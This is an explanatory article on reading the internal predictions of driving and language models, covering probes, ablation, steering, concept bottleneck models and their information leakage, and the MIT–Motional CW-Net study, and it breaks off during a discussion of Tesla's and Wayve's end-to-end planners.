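# Reading the internal predictions of driving and language models

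## What an internal prediction is

An internal prediction is information about what comes next that a trained model relies on while it computes its output. When a self-driving car brakes hard on an apparently clear road, somebody has to find out what its software predicted, if it predicted anything. The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a program that writes well must in some sense anticipate where a sentence is going. Some models output their predictions as they run. Others have no part labelled as a prediction, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can read one out of the model's internal numbers, and whether those numbers stand for anything a person would recognise as a concept.

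Companies sometimes disclose what their driving software predicted. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise robotaxi braked in the middle of a left turn across traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise submitted to the US road safety regulator, the software had predicted that an oncoming car, traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph right-turn lane, would turn right into the robotaxi's path. The other car went straight and hit the robotaxi's rear right side. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reported that software from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" when a cyclist or motorcyclist approached quickly from behind, causing the car to brake harder than necessary.

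Other incidents come with no such account. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises workplace injury data that the news site TechCrunch examined. One test driver in a Waymo car in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking, and in at least two other incidents the car braked hard for no clear reason. The software may have detected an obstacle that was not there, but that is a guess based only on the car's behaviour.

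Passengers want the answer because they need grounds for trust, designers because they are looking for faults, and courts and insurers because they have to settle liability, according to *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites a useful standard from Doshi-Velez and Kortz that an explanation should give the main factors in a decision, or whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Experiments on the inside of a network bear most directly on whether changing a factor would have changed the decision.

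### From input to output

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a camera image. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the products in many different combinations, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative total with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into h = f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and f is the simple rule. The list h that a layer produces for a particular input is its activation. It may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and how they encode information about the input is the representation.

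Training sets the weights. A program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. In the simplest case, the program checks only the final output, so nothing specifies what an internal value, such as the 212th entry of the ninth layer, should stand for.

A driving planner's training examples often come from people. In behaviour cloning, the network learns to match what an expert driver did in recorded situations. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classes this as a form of imitation learning. The network takes in camera images and outputs either steering and throttle commands or a path, which is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The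 main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network drives, usually in simulation, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score.

Older self-driving cars were more visibly divided into parts. Stanley, which completed a desert race for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and Boss, which won the agency's urban contest two years later, ran separate modules for sensing, forecasting, planning and control, as Zablocki and colleagues recount. An engineer can trace a fault to a module, but Atakishiyev and colleagues note that an error in one module passes to the next and grows. An end-to-end model is one network trained as a whole from raw input to final output. Training shapes everything in between to suit the driving task, so the model can lose the labelled stages that an engineer would have checked for faults.

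A language model has the same structure as a driving model but different inputs and outputs. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers update these lists, carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During basic training, the right answer for each example is the token that came next in a document somebody wrote.

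### Explicit and implicit, in human terms or not

An explicit prediction is a forecast that designers built the model to output, such as the future path of another car. An implicit prediction is a forecast that the model's behaviour depends on but that no part of the model was designed to output. A language model makes both kinds. Its probabilities for the next token are explicit predictions. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it helps to choose the rhyme word before starting the line. That choice would be an implicit prediction, because no output gives the word until the line reaches it.

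Driving engineers have distinguished explicit from implicit prediction for some time. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) sorts planners by this distinction. Explicit prediction can happen in a separate module that feeds forecasts to the planner, or inside the planner itself, for example in one that estimates what each road user intends and updates the estimate with every observation. Planning over such estimates may be safer when other drivers change their intentions in response to the car, though in 2019 the computation was intractable in dense traffic. With implicit prediction, the network learns to predict other road users while learning to drive, and no feature explicitly represents their intentions. This saves a module and some running time but leaves people little to inspect, which Ilievski and colleagues think hinders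 verification. The paper also includes planners that predict nothing and decide from the present state of the road.

A driving model trained end to end can still make explicit predictions. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes planners that map an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action, with no motion-prediction step. It also describes planners that learn side tasks, such as forecasting which space will be occupied. Such a forecast is explicit even when the same network produces it along with the driving path, but its relation to the path may be unclear. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) classifies fully end-to-end models as "undirected", meaning that the interaction between prediction and planning is not clearly defined.

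Predictions also differ in whether they are in human terms, meaning terms a person would use to describe the road or the text. Together with the previous distinction, this gives four combinations.

| | In human terms | Not in human terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A forecast path for another car | A predicted vector of future activations |
| **Implicit** | An unstated expectation that a pedestrian will cross | An unstated statistical regularity without a name |

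A forecast path is a simple example of an internal prediction, and it is easy to understand how one can be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed by Zoox after a collision in Las Vegas, attributes the crash to "an inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. Zoox confirmed the root cause three days after the crash.

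Engineers can train a network to predict a vector of its own future activations, the list of numbers that one of its layers will hold a second from now. They know where this prediction is and can score it by waiting a second and comparing it with the actual activations, but they may not know what any entry means. Ilievski and colleagues describe a planner's compressed representation that models both present and future states, and they note that a decoder, another network trained for this purpose, can turn it into something readable.

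The bottom row of the table covers predictions that appear in no output. A planner that slows down for a person standing at the kerb, but keeps its speed when the same person is walking away, behaves as if it expected the first one to cross. Anybody would recognise that expectation. A planner might also slow down because a certain combination of parked-car spacing, kerb height and shadow angle tended to precede slower driving in the recordings. That regularity helps to forecast what experts do next, but no driver has a word for it. Such regularities seem to be common. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) finds that learned correlations which need not reflect real causes frequently affect the output of end-to-end driving models. The boundary between the two columns is not sharp, though, because people coin words and would probably name a regularity that turned up often enough.

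### A speed that fits two forecasts

A small invented example shows why good behaviour cannot settle what a network contains. Suppose a network learns to copy the speed of expert drivers on a fast road. On a clear, dry day the experts drive at 27 metres per second, about 97 km/h. When a car from the next lane cuts in, they slow to 20. The network cannot know beforehand whether the car will cut in. If training penalises the square of the error, the best output is the average of what experts did in situations that looked the same. With a chance p of a cut-in, the average on a dry road is 20p + 27(1 − p), which comes to 27 − 7p. Let rain take off up to 3 metres per second more, in proportion to its intensity r, which runs from 0 to 1. Then

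speed = 27 − 7p − 3r.

If the network outputs 24.9, the road could be dry with a 30 per cent chance of a cut-in (27 − 7 × 0.3 = 24.9), or wet with rain at 0.7 and no chance of a cut-in (27 − 3 × 0.7 = 24.9). Any other pair for which 7p + 3r = 2.1, such as p = 0.15 and r = 0.35, gives the same output. An engineer could measure the rain and solve for p, but the engineer would be supplying the rain reading and the formula, so the result would not show whether the network ever worked out p.

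Such a network can compute the total slowdown s = 7p + 3r in at least two ways. It can store p in one entry of a layer and r in another, then weight and add them in the next layer. Or it can compute s directly from the pixels, adding up small contributions from a drifting wheel, a closing gap and a wet road surface, without storing p anywhere. Both versions give the same speed on every road, so they get the same score in training and in any driving test, and nothing in training favours the version that stores p separately. Good driving therefore does not prove that a network contains a separate, readable forecast.

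Real planners are more constrained than this. If the network also had to choose its position in the lane, and experts moved away from a car that might cut in but did not change position because of rain, the sum alone would no longer be enough. The network would have to keep the two influences distinct somehow, though not necessarily in two separate entries.

### Probing, ablating and steering

To find out which of the two networks they have, researchers must look inside. Nearly all the experiments on this subject combine three operations.

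A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a named property from activations. For the speed network, they would run many recorded drives through it, save the activations of one layer, and label each drive with whether the car cut in. Then they would fit a weighted sum of the entries to predict the label and test it on held-out drives. The network itself stays fixed. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Probes use directions because a network may spread a property over many entries. It may also store more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

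*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used probes to look for forecasts of where surrounding vehicles would be 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid, with cells 12.5 metres on a side, and trained linear probes to predict which of the 64 cells a vehicle would be in. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. This comparison is needed because a good deal about where a car will be in a second can be predicted from its present position and speed, so only the improvement over the raw input can be credited to the network. A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded. In the speed example, a probe trained on dry days would recover p perfectly by dividing the sum s by 7. On a wet and empty road, the same probe would give a 30 per cent chance of a cut-in.

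Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a representation to see how the output changes. Researchers set an entry or a direction to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the speed network has an entry for p, zeroing it on the dry road with p = 0.3 raises the speed from 24.9 to 27, and zeroing it on the wet, empty road changes nothing. If the network holds only s, zeroing s gives 27 on both roads. Jeon and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, deleting random vehicles from simulated traffic, which shows how a planner responds to a changed road but not which internal part produced the response.

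To steer a model, researchers choose a direction v and a strength α, replace the activation h with h + αv during a run, and watch the output. Raising p by 0.2 in the speed network lowers the speed by 1.4 metres per second. Raising s by 1.4 has the same effect, and a researcher could describe that change as a likelier cut-in or as heavier rain. A change in the output shows that the model uses the direction, but researchers need separate evidence that they have named the direction correctly.

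It also matters where researchers measure the effect. Jeon and colleagues took the direction their probe had learned for a chosen grid cell, averaged it over the four time horizons, and added it to the 128 numbers that represent one neighbouring vehicle in an early layer. They then used another probe at a later layer to read the planned path of the network's own car, so their result is about a decoded plan, not driving itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues measured the planner's actual outputs. They steered single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The more strongly they steered, the more the planned path shifted sideways, bent or braked.

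### Four views

Engineers and researchers hold four broad views on internal predictions. Some would make the model output its predictions in human terms. Some would leave the representation unconstrained and decode an output from it whenever a person asks for one. Others think the model already represents human concepts as sparse features, and a fourth group thinks internal representations need not match human concepts at all. They disagree about whether anyone can recover a prediction that the model never outputs, whether the model uses what a probe can decode, and whether sparse features, or sentences offered as translations of activations, reflect the model or are artifacts of the method that produced them.

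## The case for making the model state its predictions in human terms

The simplest way to have a record of what a car's software predicted is to make the software output its predictions while it drives. Cruise and Zoox could both tell the regulator what their software had wrongly expected. A second program can also check these predictions before the car acts on them. If a prediction exists only as a pattern in several hundred unlabelled numbers, somebody has to find the pattern first.

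Engineers who take this view can train one network on the whole task instead of going back to the separate modules of Stanley and Boss. They can still require the network to produce intermediate outputs, which are human-readable quantities computed between the input and the final path. The difficulty is making sure the car actually uses those quantities to drive.

### Planners with readable stages

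UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving) became the standard research example after Hu, Yang and colleagues described it in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). They argued that separate modules lose information each time one passes its output to the next. Networks that go straight from images to a path, without training on any intermediate task, had worked in simulation, but Hu and colleagues judged them not safe or interpretable enough for busy city traffic.

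UniAD first turns the images from several cameras into a grid of features seen from above. One module detects and tracks road users, and another marks lanes, dividers and crossings. A third forecasts several possible paths for each road user, and a fourth forecasts which parts of the grid will be occupied at each moment. A planner then produces the car's own path. The modules mostly pass each other queries, which are learned lists of numbers that each stand for one car or one piece of road. The boxes and lines that people can read are by-products of this exchange.

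The occupancy forecast does have a defined effect on the path. After the planner has proposed a path τ̂, an optimiser looks for the path τ with the lowest cost:

cost(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

Here Ôₜ is the map of space that the model forecasts as occupied at time t, and D grows as the path comes near an occupied cell. The first term keeps the car close to the original proposal, the second pushes it away from predicted obstacles, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. If the forecast map is empty, the second term is zero and the car keeps to the original proposal. An engineer can therefore calculate how far the forecast moved the final path.

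The planner works from the grid of features and a query for the car itself, which the motion module has updated using the queries for the surrounding traffic. It does not take the forecast paths of other cars as input. The path shown to an engineer for another car could therefore be wrong while the car's own path is right, or the other way round. Researchers have had to audit separately whether planners of this type act on what they detect.

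The UniAD team's Hugging Face page, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)*, lists an average error of 0.79 metres for the best of version 2.0's forecast paths and a collision rate of 0.29 per cent for its planned paths. These figures are open-loop, meaning that the researchers tested UniAD on recorded driving, where the other cars could not react to it (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024).

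*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point and traces several later planners to it. This line of work continues. In *UniTeD* (2026), training perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher on a composite driving measure than training them separately. Both versions had a perception stage, so the gain supports joint training, though it also suggests that engineers can keep readable stages without returning to separately trained modules.

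### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo, the robotaxi company, described a similar commercial system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. Waymo says the parts of its driving model exchange learned embeddings, which are activations with no fixed human meaning, and that all the parts are trained together. The model also produces what Waymo calls "materialized" representations of objects, semantic attributes and road network elements. Software can check these for correctness while the car is driving. Waymo also uses them to run simulations efficiently and to score driving during training.

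The model has two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this second encoder can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. A decoder uses the outputs of both encoders to forecast what other road users will do, draw maps, and generate paths for the car and signals for validating those paths. Smaller models with the same structure run on the cars themselves.

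This design gives Waymo readable forecasts without forcing everything the model uses into human terms. Software may catch errors in the list of objects, but information from the sensors can also reach the planned path through the embeddings, bypassing the list. Even a correct list therefore does not show that the path depended on it.

By August 2026, Waymo was arguing openly for keeping such structure. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* warns that pure end-to-end systems, which turn pixels into steering commands, risk "black box failures" because people cannot easily find out how they reach decisions. Waymo's cars have a separate AI-based validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail.

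The validation layer is a good argument for safety but a weaker one for readable predictions, because it checks the car's planned path. It should block a path into an oncoming car whether the main model misjudged the other driver's intentions or missed the car altogether, without having to distinguish the two errors. The same post recommends fewer, larger models, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. That is close to the view of advocates of unconstrained representations.

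Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had found pure end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo's post contains no results comparing the two designs. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt play to its biggest commercial advantage, a long head start in testing and driving data over rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which have their own answers to the black-box criticism. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that record belongs to the whole system, including its sensors, maps and validation layer, so we cannot tell from it how much the materialised objects contribute.

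### Concept bottlenecks

A stricter design, the concept bottleneck model, closes the second route by computing its decision only from scores for a list of concepts that people have drawn up. The first part of the network turns the input x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the second part turns those scores into a decision ŷ = f(ĉ).

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. They resized one layer to have one entry per concept and added a training penalty for scores that differed from human labels. One of their networks graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact can correct that score and see how the grade changes.

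The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the typical error in the grade was 0.418 with a bottleneck and 0.441 without. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard network.

Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to read the bird attributes from a standard network that had already been trained. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got between 3.1 and 3.4 per cent wrong. This is probably the best experimental argument for building concepts in from the start, because a network trained without them may not hold them in a form that a simple probe can recover.

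Their paper also explains why it is not enough for a network to produce readable outputs alongside its decision. If the network computes its concepts and its decision in parallel from the same input, editing a concept does not change the decision. If the decision depends on both the concepts and the raw input, an edit may have some effect, but the raw input still affects the decision directly, and nobody can change one concept in isolation. Waymo's design, as the company describes it, looks more like this second case.

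### What a score can carry besides its name

Even a strict bottleneck has a known weakness called leakage. A concept score has many decimal places, and a network can use them to carry information that the concept's name does not describe.

Suppose the invented speed network from earlier has to pass everything through one concept, "a car is cutting in". To keep the numbers simple, a car either cuts in or does not, and the road is either dry or under heavy rain. The experts' speeds are then 27, 24, 20 and 17 metres per second. Training could settle on these scores:

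| Situation | "Cutting in" score | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no cut-in | 0.04 | 27 |
| Heavy rain, no cut-in | 0.10 | 24 |
| Dry, cut-in | 0.90 | 20 |
| Heavy rain, cut-in | 0.96 | 17 |

The network encodes the weather in the second decimal place of the cut-in score. Reading a score above 0.5 as a cut-in is still right every time, so the concept has perfect accuracy, and the speed is always right too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as a score Ĉ that contains more information about the outcome Y than the true concept C, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). If the four situations are equally common, knowing whether a car is cutting in gives one bit of information about the speed, and the score gives two.

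The harm appears when somebody tries to use the score. Suppose the score is 0.96 on a wet road, and a safety driver sets it to zero because nobody is cutting in. This corrects the cut-in prediction but also removes the score's information about the rain. The last part of the network has learned that the lowest scores go with dry roads, so the speed rises to about 27 instead of 24.

How engineers train the two parts affects whether the concept scores leak extra information. If both parts are trained together, training pushes the concept part to encode in its scores anything that improves the decision. Engineers can instead train the concept part first and then train the decision part on its scores. This removes that pressure, but the scores may still vary with the weather by accident, and the decision part can learn to use that variation. If the decision part is trained on the true yes-or-no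 labels instead, the extra information is absent from its training data. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of soft scores in place of definite labels.

The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. In the example, rounding removes all information about the weather from the score. The best speeds the model can then give are the averages, 25.5 without a cut-in and 18.5 with one, which are wrong by 1.5 metres per second on every road. Adding a second concept for rain would be better, but the designers must then think of everything that matters, and leaving things out is what encouraged the leak. Rounding also doesn't fully prevent leakage when there are many concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes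 that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carried than the true concepts did. The excess was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embedding models, which represent each concept with several numbers instead of one. An architecture called ECBM had almost none, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score may therefore mean that the concepts carry little extra information, or that the decision ignores them. Each figure comes from a single training run.

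A score can also be right for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) traced scores back to the input and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This might happen with the bird labels used by Koh and colleagues, which gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could score "black wings" correctly by recognising a crow, even in a photograph that hides its wings.

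### A bottleneck in a working car

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put a concept bottleneck into a real car. They added a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, to a planner that was already trained (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*).

A separate perception module gives the original planner a symbolic description of the scene instead of camera images. The planner considers 146 candidate paths, 143 from a hand-designed rule and three from a network pretrained to forecast traffic. It combines each path with the scene into an activation z. A final layer turns each z into a reward, a number measuring how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest reward. The planner learned these rewards from 80 hours of expert driving.

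Kenny and colleagues took off the final layer. In its place they put a concept classifier, followed by a new reward layer that receives only the classifier's scores:

scene and candidate path → z → concept scores → reward

The researchers froze everything up to z and trained the two new parts together. Half of the training penalty was for wrong concept labels, and the other half was for choosing a different path from the original planner. The method needs human-understandable labels on the planner's own training data, which limits how many concepts are practical to include. The researchers trained versions on two datasets.

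| Training data | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 500,000 scenarios | Turning left; turning right; going straight; stopped; slow; approaching a stopped vehicle; at an intersection; within 3 metres of another vehicle |
| 3 million scenarios | Stopped; slow (1–2 m/s); fast (over 2 m/s); close to a stop sign; close to a traffic light; at an intersection; close to a pedestrian; following another vehicle; close to a cyclist; in a pickup and drop-off zone |

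Almost none of these concepts are predictions. "Approaching a stopped vehicle" comes closest, and there is no concept for a pedestrian about to cross or a car about to cut in. The scene encoder had been pretrained to forecast the movements of other road users, so z may well contain such forecasts. CW-Net displays some of the grounds for a decision, but it does not display any of these forecasts explicitly.

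In simulation, adding the bottleneck changed every measure of driving quality by less than 1 per cent. The original planner, which served as the baseline, did well when following a lane, but when starting from a stop it covered 74 per cent of the distance a human driver did, and only 81 per cent of its runs were free of collisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the project, Tomov (2026) acknowledges that the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps.

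The concept scores were much less accurate than the driving. Averaged across concepts, the classifier caught 77 per cent of instances in held-out data (recall), but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct (precision). On F1, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, "slow" scored 0.82 and "close to a cyclist" scored near zero. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless says the large dataset enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

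Kenny and colleagues reply that inaccurate concepts are often the most useful ones, because they reveal what the planner has not learned to tell apart. That is a fair point for an engineer looking for faults. But Koh and colleagues had warned that editing concepts should not be expected to give meaningful results when concept accuracy is low, and a passenger cannot tell which of the alarms is the one in four.

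### The cone and the cyclist

A safety driver let the car drive itself on a private track while a dashboard showed the concept scores as percentages. The test included surprises that the researchers had not planned.

The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" peaking just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. The new score and speed curves nearly matched the old ones, with distances of 7.37 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

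Removing the cone tested the driver's explanation directly and ruled it out. The support for the alternative is less direct, because the team changed the road but did not manipulate the score directly. A stronger test would have been to hold the score down at that spot and see whether the planner chose a path that drove on. Nobody learned what in the scene had raised the score, either. In the first version of the paper, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why.

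In a more alarming case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the score for "close to a cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team investigated and found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system braked when a collision was imminent. From outside, the car behaved just as it would have if the planner had anticipated the danger.

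The low score was a useful but ambiguous warning, because a poorly trained classifier would have produced the same score on a planner that could take cyclists into account. The planner's inputs had to be inspected to find out whether the problem lay in the classifier or the planner.

In a third case, the car got stuck before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver suspected that the zone was the cause, but the display indicated nearby parked vehicles. When the driver moved the car away from them, the closeness score fell and the car set off. The team used a different version here, in which the classifier runs alongside the original reward layer and doesn't influence the decision, so the case supports probing rather than the bottleneck.

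### What people learned from the display

Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the three track events to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the CW-Net scores, each participant chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the scene changed. Understanding improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others, and those who improved more on the reasons tended to improve more on the predictions. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the event twice. The 2024 version includes an online study of 120 people that had a comparison group. People who saw the explanations gave the driver's mistaken first belief an average agreement rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 among those who saw a generic explanation.

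To get harder scenes, the team drove for several hours on public roads in Las Vegas, with a human driving throughout for safety and CW-Net running in the background. The researchers then picked out moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. The new footage contained no cyclists, so they used scenes with pedestrians instead. These drives show that the scores can be computed in real traffic, but they do not show the planner making decisions there.

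The researchers recruited 100 people for an online study with these recordings and kept 99 after attention checks. Concept scores were shown to 51 of them, and the car's speed and steering to the other 48. After the video stopped and the screen went blank, participants answered questions about what the car's inputs were, why it was acting as it did, and what it would do if something changed. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where a positive number favours the concept scores.

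| Question | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| What are the car's inputs? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if...? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three gains in surprising events were statistically significant. The smallest was in prediction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01), which matters most to someone who may have to take the wheel. None of the differences in unsurprising events was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations do no harm in routine driving. But one of those differences was −0.51, half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, and a study of this size cannot rule out that the display makes ordinary driving harder to understand.

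### How far causal faithfulness goes

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the concept scores are the only input to the layer that makes the final choice. The design guarantees this, which is an advantage over a probe. Two candidate paths with identical scores must receive identical rewards. If the planner changes its choice, at least one score must have changed, and a log of every candidate's scores would include the change. An engineer could overwrite a score and rerun the last layer to see whether the choice depended on it.

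Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but this guarantee covers only the planner. Later in the same post, Tomov describes the car braking for a cyclist because of a backup system outside CW-Net.

It is harder to show that CW-Net's scores measure the concepts they are named after. The scores are continuous and the model's two new parts are trained together, both of which encourage leakage. CW-Net also has to choose among 146 candidate paths, so its scores must differ between paths in the same scene, or every path would get the same reward. Scores for "turning left" or "slow" can naturally differ, since some paths turn left and some are slow. But whether the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle at a given moment doesn't depend on which path it takes next. If that score varies between paths, the variation must come from something else.

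Eight or ten scores carried enough detail to reproduce the original planner's driving to within 1 per cent, even though many of the labels were often wrong. Some of that detail probably has nothing to do with what the labels describe. Kenny and colleagues measured concept accuracy and driving quality but not this leakage, so the amount is unknown.

An engineer standing where the cone had been could reasonably conclude that something in the scene had raised a score associated with stopped vehicles, and that the planner tended to brake when this score was high. To conclude that the planner had predicted a stopped vehicle, the engineer would need to know how the score responds to real stopped vehicles, empty road, and other scenes where human drivers brake. The researchers named the score before training, and training only partly made it match that name.

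## The case for a free representation with outputs decoded on request

Tesla used to build its driving software in readable stages. Its cars now run one large network instead, which takes in camera video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained why in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a keynote at a computer vision workshop in October 2025. He said the old stages were much easier to debug but made it hard to get the driving right.

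Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, has argued for the same design since 2017. Both companies still want to decode readable outputs from the network when somebody asks, without making the car's path depend on them.

### What human categories leave out

Elluswamy objects to modules mainly because engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on the speed and the situation. In one of Tesla's videos, a car moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Programmers would have to assign separate penalties to driving through a puddle and using the wrong side of the road, although anyone who can see that the road is empty knows what to do.

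This is a good argument for learning decisions from examples, but it doesn't count against readable stages. UniAD also learns its path from human driving, and it still outputs boxes and forecasts. Elluswamy's other complaint, that the interface between perception and planning loses information, is more relevant. If a perception module gives a 60 per cent probability that a dark shape is a pedestrian but reports only "pedestrian", the planner can't recover that probability. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk in June, Elluswamy called such interfaces "artificial bottlenecks". Engineers can pass probabilities from stage to stage, but Elluswamy doesn't think this works very well in practice.

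Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) set out Wayve's version of the argument in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*. They thought a perception system could learn to recognise almost anything its designers asked for, and that the hard part was knowing what to ask for. A system with a fixed list of categories may misread a person walking a bicycle. They also objected to making forecasting a separate stage, because what other drivers do next depends partly on what the car does, which the planner has yet to decide.

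Even Waymo agrees with part of this. Its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. The article also suggests that Tesla and Wayve may be playing down how modular their own systems are. Wayve's diagram of its model, for instance, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

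Elluswamy's best example is a highway video, shown in both talks. A car ahead spins out, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reaches the barrier and while it is still moving away from the Tesla's path. Elluswamy concludes that the network anticipated the rebound. If so, it implicitly predicted something that a list of current positions and speeds would not have suggested. But the network may only have learned that people brake when a car ahead starts to slide. The video fits both explanations, so an engineer needs more from the network than its steering and braking to choose between them.

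### How a side output works

Elluswamy answers that an end-to-end network can produce other outputs too. Engineers can prompt Tesla's network for occupied space in three dimensions, other road users, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. It can also produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which engineers can inspect from any side. Neither talk reports how accurate these outputs are.

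The usual way to add such an output is to attach a decoder head, a small network that turns the activation of the shared layers into something readable. If x is the camera input, E the shared layers, P the planner and D the decoder head, then

z = E(x), path = P(z), side output = D(z).

The training images need labels for the side output, such as a box around each car. Training then reduces a combined error:

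total error = path error + λ × side-output error

Here λ sets the weight of the side output's error. Both errors adjust E, so the labels affect the activation z that the planner uses. But the planner never receives D(z), so engineers can switch D off while the car drives, which saves computing time without changing the path. Later they can run saved video through the network with D switched on. Gagvani and colleagues gave their planner a head of this kind, which estimated depth during training only.

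Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes an early car built this way. The model's shared layers fed separate decoders that predicted what kind of thing each pixel showed, how far away it was, and how each part of the image was moving. Wayve trained the model on 30 hours of driving and tested it for 35 km on two urban routes outside the training data. Wayve said the model needed so little driving data partly because of the extra training through the decoders.

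If engineers freeze E and train a head afterwards, the head is a probe, and it can decode only what z already contains. Training a head together with E can add information to z that would otherwise be missing.

This extra training can affect driving a lot. In *PRIX*, Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-only planner with different combinations of side tasks and tested it on NAVSIM v1, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The benchmark's score, out of 100, combines progress, comfort and time to collision, with penalties for crashing or leaving the drivable area.

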